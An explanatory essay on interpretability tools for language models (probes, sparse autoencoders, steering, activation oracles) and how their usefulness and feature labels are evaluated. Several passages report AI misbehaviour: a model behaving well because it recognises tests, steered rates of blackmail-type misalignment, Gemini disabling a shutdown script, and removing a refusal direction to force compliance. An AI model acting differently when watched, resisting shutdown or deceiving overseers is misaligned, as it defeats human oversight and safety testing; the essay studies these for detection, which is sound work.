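# What people need from interpretability tools: comprehensible features, adjustable measurement and control over what is measured

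## How tools read the inside of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers, each of which multiplies, adds and filters numbers. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by automatically, so there is no record of what a given layer is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Its tools convert the numbers a network produces while running into something a person can read, such as a sentence, a labelled feature or a score for a concept. Most current work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one.

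### Activations, neurons and directions

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation. This list has 512 entries in the smallest model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and thousands in large models.

Researchers collect activations mainly at two places. One is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its results. The other is inside each layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), just after a simple non-linear function is applied to each number separately. The numbers at this second place are called neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) reports 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

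There is no particular reason for a single entry of the residual stream to correspond to a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. If we apply a reversible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that come next, every entry changes but the model behaves exactly as before. Neurons are more likely to correspond to single concepts because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which encourages this alignment during training, though often it still doesn't occur.

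In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues analyzed a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A single concept can also be spread across many neurons. The same model had a clear internal signal for Arabic script, and at least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to it. But a search found only one neuron with any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. Someone inspecting the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic signal. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) documents the same pattern in other language models, where neurons that each respond to many unrelated things jointly represent the compound "social security".

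The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training tiny networks to represent five artificial concepts with two numbers. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it represented more of them, but with interference, where one active concept looks like faint activity of others. This interference does little harm because rare concepts seldom occur together.

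Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to more than one concept. Bricken and colleagues calculate the average prediction loss for a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires in only one context, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires in two. The model predicts better when the neuron fires in two contexts, even though this case involves no crowding of concepts.

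For these reasons, most tools use directions instead of single entries. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each entry of the activation. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products gives one number, the activation's score on that direction. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose that a layer has only three entries and that some token produces the activation x = (1.3, 2.1, 1.0). Suppose also that the direction for "about coffee" is d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coffee score is

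0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 2.1 + 0 × 1.0 = 2.46.

Now add a second direction, d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), for "about prices", and rebuild the activation from the two:

x = 2.0 × d₁ + 1.0 × d₂ + (0.1, −0.1, 0.2).

The last bracket is the remainder, the part that these two features don't explain. Coffee now gets 2.0, while the plain score gave 2.46. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the two directions overlap, so each unit of "prices" adds 0.48 to the coffee score, and the remainder subtracts 0.02. A text about prices that never mentions coffee would still score 0.48 on coffee. This is the interference described above, so a score on a direction and a feature's share in a sum measure different things even when they have the same label.

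### Four kinds of tool

The oldest approach is to read neurons directly, which doesn't require training a second model. The user supplies inputs and sees how active each neuron is, usually next to the inputs that excite it most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) paired each neuron of an image classifier with a picture of what it detects, such as floppy ears or fur. It warned that reducing these to words loses information, because the network had several floppy-ear detectors for slightly different ears. Labelling neurons by hand is also slow. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and then scored the descriptions. Most scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8, the level at which a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

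That result helped give neurons a bad reputation that they may not fully deserve. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether it prefers a singular or a plural verb. They left a chosen set of neurons active and froze all the others at their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of learned features needed with a sparse autoencoder. Much of the earlier gap between neurons and features arose because researchers had measured the output of the MLP, where the sets needed are about 100 times larger than for the neurons inside it. However, the task covers only a narrow piece of grammar, and finding a small set of neurons does not mean that anyone can label them yet.

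To build a probe for a chosen concept, the user supplies examples with and without it, and a small classifier trained on their activations learns a direction. The probe then gives each new input one score. The simplest version, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses as a baseline, does the calculation from the coffee example for every token of the text and averages the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers, because they take a reading without influencing the network. Alain and Bengio put probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error in classifying the image fell from 94% at the first block to 31% at the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the error fell because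 the information became easier to extract. A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the user to choose a concept in advance. The user collects a very large number of unlabeled activations and trains the SAE, a second network, to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features from a dictionary. For each activation, the SAE produces a short list of features and their strengths. The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. The dictionary normally has many more features than an activation has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations of 512 entries, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

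In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths c, and the decoder turns c back into an approximation x̂:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Each row of the matrix M is one feature fᵢ, a direction of length one, so Mx is a list of scores like the 2.46 above, one per feature. The list b shifts each score up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, which switches most features off. In the example, shifts of −0.46 and −1.06 turn the raw scores of 2.46 for coffee and 2.06 for prices into the strengths 2.0 and 1.0. Other designs, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, give the encoder and the decoder separate weights.

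Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared size of the remainder, here 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, here 3.0, times a constant α that the researcher chooses. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The features must have a fixed length because the network could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features. If d₁ were twice as long and its strength half as large, the reconstruction would stay the same but the penalty would drop from 3α to 2α. The penalty also pulls strengths below their proper values, even when the right features are active. One alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

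Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature or whether the model uses it. Researchers hope the features in a sparse dictionary will have both properties, but these need their own tests.

With the newest kind of tool, the user supplies one or more activations and a question about them, and a language model trained for this purpose answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such models, called oracles, by further training existing ones. The prompt contains placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the tool rescales the activation under study to match the size of the oracle's own activations at those positions, then adds it to them. The training set had about a million examples of three sorts: questions about the instructions an assistant had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive, and the task of predicting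 the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Natural language autoencoders, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write a description without needing a question. Users don't have to label sentences as they do SAE features, but the sentences can be wrong, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

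### Steering

Researchers can also use these directions to change a model. In steering, they add a direction to an activation, or remove it, while the model is running, and the remaining layers compute from the changed activation. Adding 2 × d₁ to the example gives (2.5, 3.7, 1.0) and raises the coffee score by exactly 2. If the model then writes more about coffee, the direction has some causal influence on its output, which a score alone cannot show.

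When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction for "mouse" at the end of the first line. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

With an SAE, one can switch coffee off by subtracting 2 × d₁ from the original activation, which gives (0.1, 0.5, 1.0) and leaves the remainder in place. Setting coffee's strength to zero and passing the decoder's output, (0, 0.6, 0.8), to the next layer would also remove the remainder, so any change in behaviour could come from losing coffee, the remainder or both.

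### The properties under study

Researchers have judged these tools by quite different standards. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of SAEs and separated four outcomes. Recoverability is whether the method finds the structure that generated the data. Researchers can check it directly only where they know that structure already, as in artificial data. The other three are comprehensibility (their term is semantic interpretability), faithfulness and utility. The user's control over a tool adds two further properties, adjustability and targeting. In one line each:

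- Comprehensibility is how well a person who has a feature's description can predict what the feature does.
- Adjustability is being able to change a tool's settings, such as the fineness of its features, with known effects on its readings.
- Targeting is choosing in advance which concept or aspect of the model a tool reports on.
- Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches the computation that the model carries out.
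- Utility, the practical test beside these four properties, is how much a tool improves the result of a stated task over the best simpler method.

A feature may predict that a text is positive in tone, make the model write more positively when adjusted, or carry the model's own judgement of tone. Each claim needs a different test, because success on one does not imply success on another. Lamsiyah and colleagues also compared ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while the same procedure applied to SAE features scored 42.3, although a dictionary of features is better suited to browsing and labelling. The two methods were applied at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

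## How the requirements depend on the purpose

A company that scans millions of chatbot messages for requests for help building weapons knows what it is looking for. It needs a score that takes little compute and makes few errors, even if the score comes from a direction in the model's activations that no person could interpret. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) notes that a radiologist checking an AI-assisted diagnosis has to know whether it rests on clinically relevant features, which a map of the pixels that activated the network doesn't show. Because a tool that works very well for the company may not help the radiologist at all, its usefulness can only be judged for a specific user and task.

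### What people have wanted from interpretability

For years researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what interpretability was for. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) reviewed the reasons papers had given and found several unrelated ones. Some researchers wanted grounds to trust a model. Others wanted to discover causes in the world, to know whether a model would still work after conditions changed, to get more information from it than a bare prediction, or to check that its decisions were fair. Trust is itself ambiguous. If it means only confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score provides it without interpretability.

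Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The prediction was presumably correct on the hospital's records, because these patients received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it might have given them less care, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Tests on the old records would not have revealed this problem. Lipton infers that people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective doesn't match the real consequences of using it.

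Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion and call the gap incompleteness. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be quantified. For example, an engineer can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. A problem is incomplete when nobody can fully specify it, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, or everything that "fair" should mean for a loan decision. They see no need for explanations where mistakes are harmless or the problem is thoroughly understood, and give sorting mail by postal code as an example.

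They also describe three ways to evaluate an explanation. The most direct is to try it on the real task with the real users, such as doctors making diagnoses. An easier way is to give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The easiest involves no people and measures a numerical proxy, such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. In much SAE research, however, researchers worked hard to improve two such proxies, reconstruction error and sparsity, before they knew which tasks the improvements would help with.

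### What a scientist needs from an explanation

Someone who simply wants to know how a network works is also a user, although no decision depends on the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from an awkward case in which two research teams explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, and they contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For an explanation E, the main ones are:

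- Accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data researchers used to construct it.
- Fruitfulness is the probability that E gives to new data.
- Unification is how much better E predicts many observations together than one at a time. It is the expected value of log [P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E)].
- Simplicity can mean the number of things E assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures sometimes disagree.
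- An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises log P(data | E) − k(E), where k is its complexity.

As an example of the unification formula, suppose that, according to E, two features each fire half of the time and always fire together. The probability that both fire is then 1/2. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give only 1/4, so E scores log(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = log 2 for connecting them.

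Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Before comparing explanations of a network's mechanism, they require each one to be testable and to trace causes step by step. SAEs do only moderately well on these criteria. A feature can help to reconstruct an activation yet have little effect on what the model does, so researchers could change parts of the explanation freely. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features differs much from naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning anything about how they evolved.

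Usefulness counts here as a form of fruitfulness, because an explanation that helps with a later task has passed a test on something new. This is reasonable if the aim is truth, but users with other aims may not need the same virtues. The company with the message filter, for example, can ignore unification. There is also no fixed rule for trading one virtue against another. Where accuracy and simplicity conflict, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that can't gain in one without losing in the other. There are usually many of these, and the choice among them depends on what the explanation is for.

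### Concepts known in advance and concepts nobody thought of

The usefulness of the tools described so far depends largely on whether the user can name the concept beforehand. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to explain why SAEs lost to simple probes at detecting concepts and to plain prompting at steering in large benchmark comparisons, yet other researchers kept finding good uses for them. SAEs lost on tasks where the user started with a concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs or making a model's answers more flattering. They did well when the user was looking for the concept, as in "which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline?" The answer can be a familiar concept, since a researcher may know all about surprise and still not have guessed that it matters for clicks.

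SAEs do worse than probes at detection because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the original activation. It therefore holds less information about the text, while a probe trained on the activation can use all the information there. For steering, the main alternative to SAEs is prompting. Developers have already trained language models to follow instructions, so a model can easily follow a prompt such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

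The headline study by Movva and others is an example of the discovery task. They trained an SAE on embeddings of headlines, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole headline, and selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline. A language model then described each selected feature in words, and each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests receive more engagement". The researchers compared these with hypotheses produced by prompting a language model directly, by topic models and by counting short phrases. More of the SAE's hypotheses were statistically significant, and human raters found them more helpful.

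An unreliable feature also does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses. Suppose a "protest" feature fires on only half of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest that headlines about protests get more clicks. Once researchers have read the feature's description, they can label all the headlines for protest directly and test this without the activations.

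Nanda reports the same pattern in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs and found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When the team already had a fair idea of the concept, SAEs performed worse than linear probes and steering with simple directions.

Two groups agree on the distinction between known and unknown concepts, which is decent evidence for it. But both drew it after seeing which experiments failed, so it still needs to be tested against new ones. Peng and colleagues cite growing evidence that SAEs can compete on known concepts, especially when cost matters. They also acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still argue that the most important problems, such as steering, involve concepts we already know.

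If the distinction holds, it changes which properties a buyer should ask about. When the user supplies the concept, targeting matters most. Adjustability matters almost as much, because someone has to set the level at which the tool raises an alarm and needs to know how many false alarms to expect. Comprehensibility hardly matters, since the user wrote the description. In a search for unknown concepts, the user has no concept to target and the description is the only result, so comprehensibility is essential. How much faithfulness matters depends on the claim. The headline researchers didn't need it because their claim was about readers, and data on readers can refute it. Faithfulness is essential for a claim that a model planned its answer in advance, because that claim is about the model's computation.

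### Judging tools by results

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and would now judge its work by results on tasks. A project starts from a long-term goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when they detect a test. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task they can measure on a current model, one where success would count as real progress. They try the simplest methods first, including better prompts, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. They develop new methods only if these fail.

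In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release for misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers don't want, such as blackmail. The measured rate had dropped to 0%, but mostly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for "this is a test" by taking the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user. When they steered the model away from that direction, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

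The case supports the team's advice on methods. A direction from a single pair of prompts was enough, SAEs did no better despite years of work on them, and nobody had to find out how the model recognizes a test. The case is weaker as a measurement, because 8% is the rate for an altered model. The steering may have removed the model's suspicion, or the direction may have carried something else that makes the model behave worse. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Strong steering can also damage a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of steering strength and layer. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports more cautiously that Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion much less often and that misaligned behaviour increased "in some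 cases". Even that is enough to show that nobody should have taken the 0% at face value. The underlying problem remains. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 says it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, although the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't look inside the model. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

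Orgad and colleagues want a similar standard for interpretability in general. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They also ask how precisely the work specifies the action and how well it has been tested. In their view, researchers should compare a tool with prompting and further training, since beating other interpretability tools may not mean much. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

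One objection is that a proxy can drift from the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only cases where a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It would score very well on the benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxies, test them on different data and replace any that no longer track the goal. This is good practice, but researchers have to notice the drift first, which is hard when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

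Yogesh also worries, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, that researchers who work with a model's internals take on extra complexity and then have to compete on the chosen metric with people who ignore the internals. Research then survives if it improves the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works, even though the tools still look like interpretability.

Google DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. The task can also be to test a prediction. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make it comply with requests it would normally refuse. I see no gap in this answer for ideas that already yield predictions, but newer ideas may not yield any.

 

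Bau (2025) defends those younger ideas in a reply to Nanda, *In Defense of Curiosity*. Orgad and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that nobody can yet tell which techniques will eventually lead to something usable. They agree that exploratory work should continue, and so does Google DeepMind, which suggests a time limit. It aims for two weeks of free exploration, followed by a search for a task that would confirm the finding. Whether this is wise depends on how many valuable ideas take longer than two weeks to show promise, and there are no good figures on that. The two sides mostly disagree about how much of the field's effort should go to exploration.

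### What a reading is worth

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, objects that the pragmatic and actionable proposals both leave "concrete task" too vague. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, already has a definition, which requires the evaluator to state what might be true and how likely it is, what the user can do, what information the user sees, and how good or bad each action is in each case. A tool's value is then the best expected result with its reading minus the best expected result without it.

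Suppose a company must decide whether to release each of many models, and 10% of them have a hidden flaw. Releasing a flawed model costs 100, holding back a sound one costs 20, and the other outcomes cost nothing. Without any tool, the company should release everything, because that costs an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per model, while holding everything back costs 0.9 × 20 = 18.

Now it gets a tool that raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and for 10% of sound ones. If it holds back every model that sets off the alarm, the expected costs are:

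missed flaws: 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.0

false alarms: 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8

The total is 3.8, so the reading is worth 10 − 3.8 = 6.2 per model. A perfect tool would be worth 10.

The same tool can be worth nothing when flawed models are rare. If only 1% of models are flawed, releasing everything costs 1, while obeying the alarm costs 0.2 + 1.98 = 2.18. The company does better by ignoring the tool, even though the tool's error rates haven't changed. The comparison also has to include cheaper methods. If flawed models were as common as in the earlier example, and the company could catch 70% of them just by questioning them, with the same rate of false alarms, its cost would be 4.8. Switching to the interpretability tool would then save only 1.0, which is the tool's utility.

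Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this calculation to experiments with explanations. They work out how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people miss without explanations, and how much people improve with them. In a study where participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI's judgment raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the explanation's content. In studies where participants judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained little that people had not already worked out, and Guo and colleagues argue that their calculation would have predicted this in advance.

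They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. Such explanations can therefore help people only because people don't extract everything from the information they have. This result fits a doctor deciding about a patient, but it seems to apply less well to an audit, where the unknown is the model itself. Two models can give the same answer to the same question and have different activations, so a reading of the activations may contain information that the question and answer lack.

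Hullman warns that researchers who run experiments with users often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. If the participants in the example above believed that false alarms and missed flaws were equally bad, they would make different choices from the company, and researchers would learn little about the tool from their results.

A harder limitation is that the evaluator has to list the possible truths in advance, which someone searching for unknown problems can't do. The method is easiest to apply when the question is fixed, as it was when Guo and colleagues tested SAE explanations. They trained two models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and asked a simulated human auditor which was which. The simulated auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which received between one and five of the most important SAE features.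 Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could have used, but they raised the simulated auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five features raised it by 4.

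## What it means for a person to understand a feature

A person understands a feature if they can predict what it will do on inputs they haven't seen. This can mean predicting which texts make the feature fire (take a strength above zero), or how the model's text changes when someone turns the feature up or down. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a feature's description as a hypothesis. They count a few selected examples as weak evidence for it and correct predictions on new texts as moderate evidence. The evidence is stronger if the description also holds up on texts chosen to disprove it and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

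Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turn the input side of this hypothesis into an exact claim. Let a(q) be a neuron's activity on text q, and let ⟦E⟧ be the set of texts that fit the description E. The description is correct if, for every q in a test set,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧.

The same definition works for any feature. The difficult part is deciding what belongs in ⟦E⟧, because everyday language is vague. For example, people disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 themselves.

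### A convincing label can be wrong

Public SAEs usually come with a label for every feature, written by a language model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked some of these labels for Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee", "espresso" and coffee terms in German and Japanese, but missed "portafilter" and "ristretto". A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned this feature down and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, it wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

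Someone with only the two labels could not tell which feature fires on coffins. The layer 29 feature also shows why comprehensibility differs from monosemanticity, which means responding to only one thing. The feature responds to one thing, a run of letters, and anyone who knew this could predict well when it fires, but its label names something else. Ronge and colleagues found similar errors in a "Morocco" feature that fired on other words containing "mor", and in a feature for hazards and influential experiences that fired on photographic exposure. They picked their examples by hand, so the study shows that such errors are easy to find but not how common they are.

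Asking people whether a description looks plausible is a weaker test than asking them to predict the feature's behavior. *From Input to Output*, a 2026 paper on an automated system for describing features, reports that two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of 40 interpretations without seeing the system's scores. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the system's on 38 of the 40, and the other's on 37. This is good agreement, but a rater could also find "references to coffee" plausible for a feature that also responds to coffins, if none of the examples shown mentioned one.

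### How automated scoring works

Since a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have language models both write the descriptions and test them. The procedure that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used is typical:

1. Pick 200 features at random, leaving out those that almost never fire.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 of the texts on which it fires most strongly.
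3. Have a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, write a short description of what these texts have in common.
4. Put together a test set of 50 texts on which the feature fires, at varying strengths, and 50 random texts on which it doesn't.
5. Give the description and the test texts to a separate GPT-4o-mini, which predicts for each text whether the feature fires.
6. Count the share of correct predictions. This is the feature's score.

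Guessing would give 0.5. The features of a standard SAE design scored 0.90 on average.

There are several variants. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared four of them:

- Detection is the kind of test above, in which a judge classifies whole texts.
- Fuzzing marks some of the words in a text, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the feature fires.
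- Simulation requires the judge to predict the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons this way.
- Purity measures how far a feature's strongest activity is confined to texts that fit the description.

### Why strong examples mislead

A description can fit all the texts that activate a feature most strongly and still be wrong about other texts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's method tested each description on ten texts, five with the strongest activity and five random ones. The description fits the five strong texts, so the test can reveal the mistake only if a random text contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does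 is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it covers.

To look for such mistakes directly, Huang and colleagues took 300 of OpenAI's neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description, and the researchers put these into sentences and recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of texts for strings that made the neuron fire and checked whether these fit the description. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fit its description, and only 50% of the texts that made it fire matched the description. One "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

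Among these 300 descriptions, the original score had almost no relation to the results of the new test (a correlation of −0.1). All of them had originally scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation. Still, a high original score did not guarantee a good result on the new test.

### Precision and sensitivity

Precision is the share of the texts on which a feature fires that fit its description. Sensitivity is the share of the texts that fit the description on which the feature fires. Suppose that a "coffee" feature fires on 100 texts, 80 of them about coffee, in a collection that contains 400 coffee texts. Then

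precision = 80 / 100 = 80%

sensitivity = 80 / 400 = 20%.

By these definitions, OpenAI's neurons had a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 64%. Huang and colleagues call the 64% "precision" because they treat the description, rather than the feature, as the predictor.

When the coffee feature fires, a user can be fairly confident that the text is about coffee, but they learn almost nothing when it doesn't fire. If the collection has 100,000 texts, 0.40% of them are about coffee, and so are 0.32% of the texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

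This problem barely lowers the automated score. Suppose the judge applies the description "about coffee" without error. It will be right on 40 of the 50 texts where the feature fires and on nearly all of the 50 where it doesn't, because on average only 0.16 of those concern coffee. The score is about 0.90, the same as the average for the trained SAE above, although this feature misses four out of five coffee texts.

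A feature can have low sensitivity because it fails to fire on some relevant texts, or because its description is too broad, for instance if a feature described as responding to coffee responds only to coffee prices. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, excluded the second cause by leaving descriptions out of the test. They collected 15 texts on which a feature fired, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. They applied this test to a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B.

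Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, the researchers showed people a feature's real examples next to another text without saying where that text came from. People rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to make the feature fire as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts on which the feature had fired. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than to poor imitations.

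The 82 features are only 6% of the high-scoring features, though their true share of the whole dictionary is uncertain. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and features that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples. One known reason a feature fails to fire where it should is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" fires in place of a general "math" feature.

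Such gaps do little harm when researchers are only looking for hypotheses, as with the "protest" feature for headlines, but they would be dangerous in a filter for harmful requests.

### How much the score depends on the procedure

A score is useful for choosing features only if it stays roughly the same when someone repeats the test with different but equally reasonable settings. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one setting at a time for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

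ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the differences between features don't survive the change. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The results for Pythia and Apertus, in that order, were:

| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
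| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The low values for the collection of texts are partly justified, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That reason doesn't apply to the random draw, which picks different examples from the same collection. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of all variation in scores and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Someone who compared two SAE designs using one draw each could easily mistake a difference between the draws for a difference between the designs.

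Averages hide most of this variation. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. But when features were ranked by detection, simulation or purity, the ten best in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

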